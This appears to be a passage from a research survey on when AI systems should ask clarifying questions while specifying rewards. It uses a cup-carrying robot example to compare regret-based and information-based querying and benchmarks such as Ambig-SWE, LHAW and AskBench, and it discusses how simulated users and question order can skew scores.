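| vase | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| person | 1/3 | 2/3 | **1/6** |
| both, whatever the first answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The vase question is worth less, even though breaking the vase carries the larger penalty, because route B already avoids the vase. Asking it can save only the two-step detour, and only if the designer doesn't mind a broken vase.

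With a penalty of 0.5 points per question, the person question is the only one worth asking on its own. Asking the vase question afterwards gains nothing, because a "yes" to the person question leaves R3 as the only reading, and after a "no" the vase question saves 0.5 points, the same as its penalty.

Judging questions one at a time can still mislead. On its own, the vase question saves less than it costs, but after a "yes" to it, the person question would save a whole point. A system that asks about the vase first, and about the person only after a "yes", has no regret and an average cost of 5/6. Asking only about the person gives the same total, 0.5 in cost plus 1/3 in regret.

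The cost of 0.5 is made up, and real costs are hard to estimate. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar trade-off between the effort of specifying a task and the errors that remain. It suggests measuring effort by, for example, the number of words a person types, but its experiments give everyone five minutes, which avoids the problem.

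### Questions that never come up

Which of the two questions is better depends on the probability the system assigns to each reading. If those probabilities are the shares from the earlier sample of 16 reward programs (12 for R1, three for R2 and one for R3), the expected regret without questions is 0.875. The vase question lowers it to 0.125, while the person question lowers it only to 0.75. The system should now ask about the vase, although the designer and the room are unchanged.

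If none of the programs has a term for closeness, the system has no reason to ask about the person. If it considers only R1 and R2, with equal probability, it expects half a point of regret from route B, but a designer who holds R3 loses 2 points. A system that considers only R1 expects no regret and asks nothing, so to the designer it looks the same as a system that has good reason to be sure.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent in this position that pushes a box over a rug and dirties it, unaware that this is a side effect. The paper's remedies are user feedback and changes to the environment. The cup robot would get feedback only after it had passed too close to somebody, but the designer could move the vase to a shelf beforehand.

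### Information is not the same as regret

Some methods choose the question whose answer should reveal most about the true reward, whether or not that answer would change the robot's route. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends the earlier method that treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In its example, Alice adjusts a flight-booking agent's reward until the agent picks a $7 nonstop flight, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights. The agent later books one. Alice's final reward showed only which of the available flights was best, so it couldn't show how she felt about overnight flights.

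In this method, Alice chooses between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One leads to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight. She would normally want neither, because the $7 flight is better than both, but choosing the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

The method picks the query with the highest *expected information gain*:

I = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | true reward) ]

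H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large if the system can't predict the answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the true reward were known, for example because Alice might make a mistake.

In the cup example, a query could show the designer two routes and ask which is better. Assume that the designer chooses by the same formula as in the earlier method, with β at 1. A difference of 2 points between the routes then leads to the wrong choice about 12% of the time. With the three readings equally likely, the comparisons give:

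| Routes compared | Expected information (bits) | Fall in expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| A and C | **0.66** | 0.22 |
| B and C | 0.43 | **0.43** |

A and C differ by 3 points under every reading, so the designer seldom gets this comparison wrong, and it provides the most information. But that information is mostly about whether the vase matters. Comparing B with C lowers regret almost twice as much because it usually settles whether the robot should keep its distance. Even that comparison isn't worth a penalty of 0.5, although the question about the person was worth it when the designer made no mistakes.

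Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on flight shopping and on navigation in a small grid world, with a simulated designer answering all the questions. After as few as five questions, choices from short, random lists of rewards led to better behaviour in new environments than repeated choices from a full list of 10,000. Selecting the lists by information gain did better still. Longer lists helped most at the start, but the simulation assumed that people choose equally well from long and short lists, which the team calls unrealistic.

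They also let the designer set one or a few weights while the system fixes the others. For the cup robot, the designer could move a slider for the closeness penalty and watch the route switch from B to C as the penalty passed 2.

The method can't learn about a feature that is absent from the training environment. Its uncertainty can also be low because it makes a wrong assumption about the reward. In one experiment, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but one version of the method assumed that each feature counted separately. That version ended up with little uncertainty and high regret in new environments. A system that asks questions only until its uncertainty is low would stop too early in this case.

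### Asking for permission

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) starts from a stricter rule: an agent may change something only if it knows the user allows it. The paper divides the features of the environment into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it must leave alone and those it is unsure about. Until the user answers, the agent treats the features it is unsure about as forbidden. The cup robot would therefore plan to take route C and ask a question only to find a better route.

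The method picks the query with the smallest worst-case loss compared with any other query of the same size, without assigning probabilities to the answers. Under R1, permission to break the vase would make route A available, worth 8 points, and permission to pass close to the person would make B available, worth 7. C is worth 5. If the system asks only about the person, it could miss a gain of 3 points when the designer doesn't mind the vase being broken. If it asks only about the vase, it could miss a gain of 2. It therefore asks about the vase, whereas minimizing expected regret favors asking about the person when the readings are equally likely.

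Many people would find it strange for a robot to ask whether it may break a vase to save six steps. The method recommends asking because it doesn't account for how unlikely a "yes" is. But the method therefore works without estimating such probabilities, which is hard to do well, and a robot that never asks still won't harm any feature on its list.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh also ask fewer questions by ignoring features that no best plan would change. In their main example, a robot has to cross a building with three boxes and three doors to turn off a switch. One box and one door never matter, whatever the user says about the others. In simulated navigation tasks, their algorithm found queries much faster than a more exhaustive search, and its queries were better than those from the best known heuristic.

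If somebody blocks route C, neither remaining delivery is known to be safe. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, handle this case by having the robot ask one question at a time until it finds a permitted plan or can tell that none exists. They do use probabilities here, and their example shows why the order of the questions matters. Two routes to a switch share one required permission, which the user grants with probability 0.5, and each route also needs its own permission, granted with probability 0.6. Asking about the shared permission first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes at once. Starting with the permission the user is most likely to grant takes 2.24.

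A system can also use regret to decide when to stop asking. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, the system asks questions until the minimax regret of the remaining rewards falls to an acceptable level. For R1, R2 and R3, minimax regret starts at 2. The person question lowers it to 1 or 0, but the vase question leaves it at 2 if the answer is "yes". A designer who can accept a regret of 1 would therefore need to answer only the person question. Minimax regret takes much longer to calculate than the best worst-case return, so the paper suggests recalculating it only after every few questions. In the paper's experiments, however, policies chosen by minimax regret had much lower true regret than those chosen by worst-case return.

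### When a language model is unsure

The methods above need somebody to list the features or candidate rewards. A language model can write such a list and estimate how sure it is. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) use that estimate to decide when a robot should ask which features of a scene matter. The robot learns by imitating demonstrations, not from a reward, but its instructions can also leave out things the person cares about. For example, a person who demonstrates "throw away the can" might walk straight to the bin past a shirt on the floor but go around a drill, without mentioning electronics.

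The system looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ in a way the instruction doesn't explain. It tells GPT-4 what was in each scene and that the person behaved differently. GPT-4 lists preferences that could explain the difference, with confidence scores that add up to 1. If one explanation stands out, the system adopts it. If the entropy of the scores is above 1.0, the system asks the person to describe their preference.

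The entropy was higher for personal tastes, such as a favourite food, than for common preferences, such as avoiding hot objects. The team chose the threshold of 1.0 after seeing these values, so the results don't show how well the threshold works on new tasks. In a study with 12 participants, policies trained on people's own descriptions did better than policies trained on GPT-4's guesses. Participants also found describing a preference much less frustrating than picking the relevant features from a list. The wording of a question can therefore affect the cost c, even when the information requested is the same.

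But entropy doesn't measure how much an answer would change what the robot does. Suppose GPT-4 assigns a third of the probability to each of three rewards that ignore closeness and differ only in whether the vase penalty is 6, 7 or 8. The entropy is as high as for R1, R2 and R3, but the robot takes route B in all three cases, so asking which penalty is right would have no value.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes *CIGAsk*, which trains a language model to decide when to ask and what to ask about. The tasks involve answering questions, not writing rewards. For example, a user asks for the amount of an operating loss carryforward, and the table lists one for 2018 and another for 2019. An untrained model asks for "more context", the user repeats the question, and the model gives a wrong figure. The trained model asks which period the user means and gets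 the figure right.

Two rewards produce this behaviour, in addition to one for the final answer. The first adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous question. It subtracts 0.3 if the model asks about a clear question or fails to ask about an ambiguous one. The second scores the reply that the model's question brought in:

IG = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

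P comes from a frozen copy of the model. When the team instead used the model being trained to score its own questions, the overall score for its answers fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

On questions about financial reports, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. When trained without the first reward, it asked about only 17% of the ambiguous questions. Without the second, it still asked about 76%, but its answers after asking were less accurate. Each figure comes from a single training run.

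The model asked for clarification on 26% of the clear questions, and only 16% of this dataset is ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, about three in five of the questions on which it asked for clarification were clear. Designers who mostly give clear instructions might find such a system tiresome.

The second reward measures information, so if the designer always answers correctly, both cup questions have the same average score across the three readings. The reward does include a 0.3 penalty for an unnecessary question, but that penalty doesn't depend on the consequences of a wrong guess.

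### Open questions

A question such as "Is there anything in the room I should be careful about?" can bring up a point that isn't on the system's list. It works only if the designer thinks of that point, but hearing the question may prompt them to.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared open questions with two narrower kinds: yes-or-no questions and invented examples for the person to judge. GPT-4 asked the questions and then predicted how each person would judge new cases. The 388 participants gave their views on which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote down their preferences without being asked any questions.

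GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than these written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Many of the differences could be due to chance. Yes-or-no questions did better in every domain, and open questions did especially well for articles. Participants generally found answering questions as easy as writing a description, and often easier. They also said the questions raised points they hadn't thought of.

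For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's written descriptions than with no information about those people. Chance may explain this, but some people also contradicted themselves. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". A reward designer who says "never go near people" may also be surprised by how much that rules out.

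### Learning from something other than an answer

A demonstration can sometimes replace a question. If the designer carries the cup once along a carefully chosen route, only one of the three readings still fits, which removes the full point of expected regret.

*Masked IRL* combines demonstrations with vague instructions. A simulated robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and the instruction is something like "Stay away" or "Table". GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. It then proposes clearer instructions that would explain why the paths differ, such as "Stay away from the laptop".

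Its proposals included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Picking at random would succeed about 42% of the time, since "Stay away" could refer to three objects and "Table" could mean near or far. GPT-4o then marked which parts of the robot's input mattered for the task:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
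| clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

When the instruction was ambiguous, GPT-4o marked too much as relevant. Clarification removed many of these mistakes but slightly lowered recall, so GPT-4o missed a little more of what mattered. Missing something relevant can be the worse error in a reward function, because an irrelevant term may only slow down learning, whereas leaving out a term for the laptop could lead to coffee being spilled on it.

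The team also trained reward models on the clarified instructions. On new preferences, the full method picked the better of two paths 21.4% more often than an older method trained on the ambiguous instructions. This probably overstates the benefit of clarification, because the full method also changed how the reward model learns, and the team used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification. Each test also involved only one preference about one object, and a path that avoids both a vase and a person would be harder to explain.

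A robot can also learn some things by looking. Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, sent a four-legged robot to find "the barrel with the hazardous content". It removed tarps from two barrels and read the signs underneath. Over 15 tasks, its success rate was within 7 percentage points of that of a reference system with ideal information. The method assumes that the robot can see everything it needs once it looks in the right place. The cup robot could learn by looking that the vase is plastic, but not whether its owner is fond of it.

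### What the methods assume about the person who answers

| Method | What the person does | What the method assumes | Who provided the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindermann and colleagues | chooses between rewards | knows the true reward implicitly, but sometimes chooses wrongly | a simulated designer |
| Zhang, Durfee and Singh | allows or forbids changes | has a correct answer for every feature | a simulated user |
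| Peng and colleagues | describes a preference | has a hidden preference and can put it into words | 12 people |
| Li, Tamkin and colleagues | answers questions freely | has preferences, but can't describe them perfectly | 388 people |
| *Masked IRL* | demonstrates the task | usually shows a path that suits the preference | simulated demonstrations, in the test with vague instructions |
| Li, Wu and Meng | answers questions | has one correct intention and cooperates | GPT-4o, which knew the intention |

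These assumptions are reasonable for a financial table, where the user meant one year or the other. They are less safe for the distance to the person in the room. Suppose the designer has a settled view on the distance with probability p and otherwise says "I don't know", which gives the system no new information. Asking about the distance then lowers expected regret by 2p/3 points. If asking carries a penalty of 0.5, the question is worth asking only if p is above 3/4.

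Asking a question may also influence the designer's view. Li, Tamkin and colleagues checked for this by comparing people who had answered GPT-4's questions with people who had only written a description. The two groups judged the test cases similarly, which is some reassurance. But comparing group averages would miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out, and questions about articles or email addresses may influence people less than a question about something they have never considered.

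A designer may also favour route C when choosing between videos but route B when naming a number of extra steps, as in the earlier example. If a system asks one of these questions and treats the answer as correct, it will calculate that no regret remains, so it has no reason to ask the other.

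## What does a fidelity score measure once questions are allowed?

When a system can't ask the designer questions, its fidelity score depends on how well its default choices match the reference. When the evaluator allows questions, the score also depends on whether the system notices that something is missing, asks about it in a way the designer can answer, and uses the answer. Allowing questions can therefore reverse the ranking of two systems.

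Suppose one system always writes R2 and never asks. Another writes R1 by default, but when it may ask questions, it asks about both the vase and the person and follows the answers. Their regrets are:

| System | R2 is the reference, no questions | R2 is the reference, questions allowed | R3 is the reference, no questions | R3 is the reference, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| writes R2, never asks | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
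| writes R1 unless told otherwise | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Without questions, the first system looks more faithful under both references. With questions, the second does at least as well under both.

A simple model separates the abilities involved. Let g be the chance that the system's default is right, n the chance that it notices the gap and asks, a the chance that the question brings a usable answer, and u the chance that the system uses the answer correctly. If these are independent, and the system otherwise falls back on its default, then

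P(right) = n·a·u + (1 − n·a·u)·g

Two very different systems can get similar scores. A system that guesses right 80% of the time and never asks scores 0.80. A system that guesses right 40% of the time, but has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the other steps, scores 0.84.

The experiments that come closest to measuring these abilities test agents that fix code, do office tasks or answer exam questions, not systems that write reward code. The steps are the same in reward design, but the rates may differ. Using the answer is probably harder in reward design. An agent that learns which colour a spreadsheet header should have can just enter it, but a system that is told "keep well clear of people" still has to choose a distance and a penalty, and a penalty of 1 point would leave the robot on route B.

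### Full, hidden and interactive

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified under three conditions. In the *full* condition, the agent receives the original issue and hints from the developers' discussion of it. In the *hidden* condition, it receives only a summary that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to make it too abstract for an agent to solve the issue. In the *interactive* condition, the agent receives the same summary but can question a *simulated user*, another instance of GPT-4o with access to the full issue.

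All six models solved significantly more tasks in the interactive condition, where they could ask questions, than in the hidden one, with a relative gain of up to 74%. They solved significantly more again in the full condition. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate in the interactive condition was 89% of its rate in the full condition. The figure was up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1.

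These figures don't measure whether the models noticed a gap, because the prompt in the interactive condition told them that the user had hidden details and that they should ask. Without explicit encouragement, they almost never asked. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which the full condition didn't reveal, so an agent could learn more by asking than the complete instruction contained.

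A separate experiment tested noticing. Each agent received either the full issue or the summary, at random, and could decide whether to ask. Asking was correct only for the summaries, so an agent that never asked would be right about half the time. The prompts encouraged questions to three different degrees:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
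| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | **89%** |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | **84%** | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | **63%** |
| DeepSeek-v2 | **69%** | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | **52%** |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Stronger encouragement made Sonnet 4 better at spotting gaps but DeepSeek-v2 worse, so the wording of the prompt can change which model looks best. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may well do better.

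Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions in this experiment, but it sometimes guessed well. For a vague issue about how software should read two-digit years, it used its knowledge of internet standards to write a correct fix. *Ambig-SWE* raises the possibility that such knowledge includes memories of the original task. If so, a high score in the hidden condition would partly measure recall.

Qwen 3 Coder also made poor use of some answers. When it asked which files to change, it solved 52% of the tasks, compared with 55% when it didn't ask. Its logs show that it received the file locations but searched the code for them anyway. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks when it had this information and 38% when it didn't. The models chose when to ask, so the tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

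### Deleting one or two details

A summary removes many details at once. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model identify individual pieces of information in a complete instruction and delete one or two of them. They released 285 of these shortened instructions: 100 from SWE-bench Pro, 100 from MCP-Atlas (a benchmark for using software tools), and 85 from TheAgentCompany (a simulated workplace).

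Pu and colleagues classified each shortened instruction by running agents on it several times and comparing the results. The last column gives the counts for the 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany:

| Class | What happened | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| outcome-critical | every attempt failed | 146 |
| divergent | some attempts succeeded, and the results varied | 54 |
| benign | every attempt succeeded | 15 |
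| new task | every attempt failed the original test in the same way, but did what the shortened instruction requested | 18 |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the original MCP-Atlas tasks in at least one of three attempts, because the team had selected tasks it could solve. After one deletion, its success rate fell to 60.5%, and allowing questions raised it by 13.2 points to 73.7%. After two deletions, the rate fell to 38.7%, but allowing questions raised it by 41.9 points to 80.6%.

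Oddly, the model ended up with a higher score when the instructions were missing more information. A larger gap may be easier to notice, but the samples are also small. The 100 MCP-Atlas instructions contain 162 deletions, so only 38 of them can have a single deletion, and a gain of 13.2 points is five of those 38 tasks.

Allowing questions also changed the ranking of models on the shortened SWE-bench Pro instructions:

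| Model | Share of attempts with a question | Solved without questions | Solved with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | **79%** | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | **91%** |

Sonnet 4.5 scored highest without questions and did not improve when they were allowed. GPT-5.2 tied for last without questions but scored highest with them. The score without questions is more relevant to a robot that has to act alone, and the score with questions is more relevant to one whose designer is available, so neither is a model's "real" fidelity.

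An instruction can still seem complete after a detail is deleted. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34. Without the ages, it becomes a request to find all users, which is also a valid task. An agent that lists everybody has followed the instruction but fails the original test. Asking about ages would help it pass, but it has no reason to suspect anything is missing.

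They therefore removed the new tasks before assembling the 285. However, their filter catches a new task only if all attempts reach the same answer. In another of their examples, an instruction to make a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue (#87CEEB) becomes one to change the background colour, which also reads as a complete request. If three agents chose three different colours, the filter would presumably miss the new task, and their failures would count as evidence of missing information.

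The cup instruction has the same problem. Deleting the last part of "Bring the cup to the table without breaking the vase" leaves the short instruction from the running example. A reader can't tell from the remaining words whether it is an incomplete statement of R2 or a complete statement of R1.

### Scoring the questions themselves

An agent that asks about everything could get a high score while annoying its user. Pu and colleagues therefore report *gain per question*, the improvement in success divided by the number of questions asked. On MCP-Atlas, asking questions raised the success rates of both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by 32 points. Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 only 0.07, because it asked far more questions.

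Systems that hardly ask can score well on this ratio. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, at 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of attempts and improved by 4.8 points. GPT-5.2 improved by 6.5 points there, with a gain of 0.04 per question. Which is preferable depends on how much of a burden each question is, as with the two questions about the vase and the person.

The agent's beliefs about how much its questions burden the user also affect the result. When the prompt described the user as a busy executive, Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions on MCP-Atlas, and its average progress on the tasks improved by 16.7 points. When the prompt described the user as sitting beside it and waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions on the same tasks, and its average progress improved by 25.6 points.

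Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions help in software tasks. They removed different kinds of information from issues and used Shapley values, which divide credit among several factors, to estimate how much each kind contributed to success. Error details, such as the message, had the largest estimated contribution, well ahead of descriptions of what the software should do instead. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so this order is tentative.

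They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask specific questions about information that matters and that the user can provide. On 250 tasks, the same coding agent achieved these results with answers to questions from different models:

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
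| none needed, full issue given | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, so its clearer advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. It reached 88% of the success rate with the full issue, but this overstates how much the questions helped, because the agent reached 54% of that rate without asking anything. Removing information lowered the agent's success rate by 19.2 points, and CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of them, or 75%. The percentages from *Ambig-SWE* also count tasks that the models would have solved without asking.

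About 26% of CLARITI's questions were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's, and a slightly smaller share than GPT-5's were about the expected behaviour. That makes sense when the goal is to pass tests. In reward design, much of the missing information is about what the designer wants, such as how close the robot may pass to a person, and error messages don't provide it.

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) score the answer and the questioning separately. Their benchmark, AskBench, contains 800 conversations based on existing exam-style questions. In half of them, a model has removed or blurred important details. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. A checklist records what is missing. The other half contain confident false claims that the model being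 tested should correct.

These are the results for the conversations with missing details. *Coverage* is the share of answered questions in which the model had first obtained everything on the checklist:

| Model | Correct answers | Coverage | Conversations with an unnecessary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
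| same model, trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| same model, trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model obtained the missing details before answering, or how often it asked unnecessary questions. Gemini answered more than half the questions correctly but rarely obtained all the missing details first. Some of the questions were multiple choice, so it could sometimes pick the right option without those details. The two trained versions gave almost the same number of correct answers, but one asked unnecessary questions nearly five times as often as the other.

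The score also depends on the rules of the conversation. In a stricter version, the model had to use its first turn for a question and its second for the answer. On the conversations with false claims, Gemini's accuracy fell from 84% to 1%, because it answered in the first turn in 387 of 400 cases. That low score mostly measures whether the model followed the turn-taking rule.

### A user with all the answers

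In all four studies, a language model plays the user and answers from a complete hidden specification. If the specification doesn't contain an answer, the simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* replies that it doesn't have that information. One of the simulators in *LHAW* is instructed not to guess or use common sense. These rules stop the simulator from inventing requirements and make the experiment easy to repeat. They also fix the user's intent before the conversation starts, so no question can change it.

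The score measures whether the agent recovered the deleted text. In the spreadsheet example, the simulated user always wants #87CEEB, but a person who writes "change the background colour" may be happy with any readable colour. An agent that asks will probably pass and one that picks a similar blue may fail, although a real user might not notice the difference.

Suppose the hidden specification for the cup robot is R2, which mentions the vase but not people. A system that asks how close the robot may pass to somebody gets no useful answer. In CLARITI's training, this question would count as unanswerable, because "answerable" means that the full issue contains the answer. Only about 37% of the questions from CLARITI and GPT-5 met this standard, but real users might have been able to answer some of the others. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig accept that people may know more or less than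 their issue contains. Training on this standard could still teach a system not to ask about people, even when the designer has never thought about them and most needs to hear the question.

Pu and colleagues study only requests that lack essential information. They deliberately leave out requests with several valid interpretations, which would exclude the cup instruction. Zhao and colleagues note that AskBench doesn't fully capture conversations in which the user's goals evolve. In AskBench, the same model simulates the user and marks the answer, so a mistake about what the question originally meant could affect both the simulated user's replies and the marks. Their checks with other judges suggest that the final marks are fairly stable, but they tested the judge's intermediate decisions less thoroughly.

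### Replacing the simulator with people

Two recent studies compared simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

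The simulators were easier to work with than people because they tended to provide more details at once and pushed back less when something went wrong. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. If a customer volunteers the order number and the reason for a return, the agent doesn't have to notice that they are missing. A simulator can therefore inflate a score that is meant to include noticing such gaps.

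In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator more realistic by prompting GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people they had studied. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The people also disagreed with the benchmark about what counted as success. They rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark had marked as failures, and rated as unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of those it had marked as passes. They couldn't necessarily see every change in the company's database, so the benchmark may sometimes have been right. But a disagreement this large would affect any estimate of how much questions help.

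Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, measuring difficulty by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a GPT-4o customer. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in these tasks.

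With US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of attempts at the level where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of the improvement on the first group is expected, because tasks chosen for five failures in a row will often go a little better on another try, but that hardly explains the drop from 60% to 39%. Across all six levels, the agent averaged 45.2% with US participants and 50% in simulation, so comparing only the averages misses much larger errors in both directions.

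The agent's success also varied with the customer's dialect. It completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Describing the customers only as "human users" would hide this difference.

These results come from customer service, and Zhou and colleagues warn that they may not apply to coding. In both studies, the people also role-played customers whose goals somebody else wrote. This setup tests whether simulators communicate like people, but not what happens when a person works out what they want during the conversation.

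### When the question settles the answer

Suppose the cup robot's designer wants to protect the vase but has no view on how close the robot may pass to a person. The evaluator records R2 as the reference. One system then asks, "Should I keep well clear of people?" The designer thinks about this for the first time, says yes and means it. The system writes R3, and its robot takes route C. Another system writes R2 without asking, and its robot takes route B. Each system's regret depends on whether the evaluator fixes the reference before or after the designer answers.

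R3 has a regret of 2 when measured against the earlier reference, R2, so by that standard asking made the reward worse. When the later reference, R3, is used instead, the regret of the reward that chose B rises from 0 to 2, although neither its code nor the robot's behaviour has changed. This is like criteria drift, except that a question rather than a result changes the standard. A simulated user with a fixed specification can't show this effect.

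If the evaluator always uses the later reference, the system's choice of question helps determine the standard it is judged by. Another system might have asked, "Is it worth four extra steps to stay further from somebody who has already moved aside?" The same designer might have said no, which leaves R2 as the target. Each system could then have no regret by its own reference and a regret of 2 by the other's, even though neither misled the designer.

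There is some reason to expect such effects, because people often value something more when they own it, which psychologists call the *endowment effect*. In the cup example, one designer could start with route B and say how many extra steps they would accept for the robot to keep clear. Another could start with route C and say how many steps the robot would have to save before they gave up the extra clearance. If the first says two and the second says six, the implied penalties are 1 point and 3 points, which lead to different routes.

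The psychologists Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed *query theory* in 2007 to explain the endowment effect. According to the theory, people value an item by asking themselves a series of questions, and the earlier questions have more influence. Owners start with reasons to keep the item, while buyers start with reasons to keep their money. If the same applies to reward design, asking about startled visitors before asking about cold coffee could produce a larger closeness penalty than the reverse order. An evaluator could test this by giving different designers the same two questions in random order.

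But people can give different answers without valuing the thing itself differently. In *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020) found that owning an item didn't change people's beliefs about its quality or appropriate market price. They link the endowment effect to whether people think they are getting a good deal. A robot's extra steps have no market price, so this explanation may not apply directly, but it is a reason not to treat every difference between two answers as a change in what the designer cares about.

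### What to report

A useful report would let readers see how much of a score comes from guessing, how much from asking, and how much from the choice of reference. Suppose a system writes R1 when it can't ask. When it can, it asks the designer about the person, hears that it should keep clear, and writes R3. Its results could look like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| reference before questions | R2, from the designer's notes before the first question |
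| reference after questions | R3, from an interview after the last question |
| regret without questions | 5 by the earlier reference, 3 by the later one |
| regret with questions | 2 by the earlier reference, 0 by the later one |
| number and cost of questions | one question, at 0.5 points |
| who answered | the designer, with no script |
| independent readers | 10 out of 10 protect the vase; 6 choose route B and 4 choose route C |

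The question reduces regret by 3 points under either reference, well above the penalty for asking, so the benefit here doesn't depend on when the evaluator fixed the reference. If the system had started with R2, the same question would have raised regret by 2 points under the earlier reference and lowered it by 2 under the later one, so readers would need to know which reference the evaluator used.

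The report should also include the prompt that told the system it could ask questions, since a short note about a busy user cut Sonnet 4.5's questions from 186 to 124 in *LHAW*. If a language model answered the questions, the report should identify the model and the specification it had. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The report can then show whether the ranking stayed the same. For a question about the designer's own wishes, those people should work without a script on tasks they care about.

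The independent readers should see only the instruction and a description of the room, and choose a route before anyone asks them about vases or people. In the example, they all protect the vase, so a reward that favors breaking it is clearly wrong. Only 21 of the 45 pairs of readers agree on what distance to keep from the person, so a regret of 2 points for choosing route B or C is weak evidence of a mistake, unless this designer had already decided what distance to keep.
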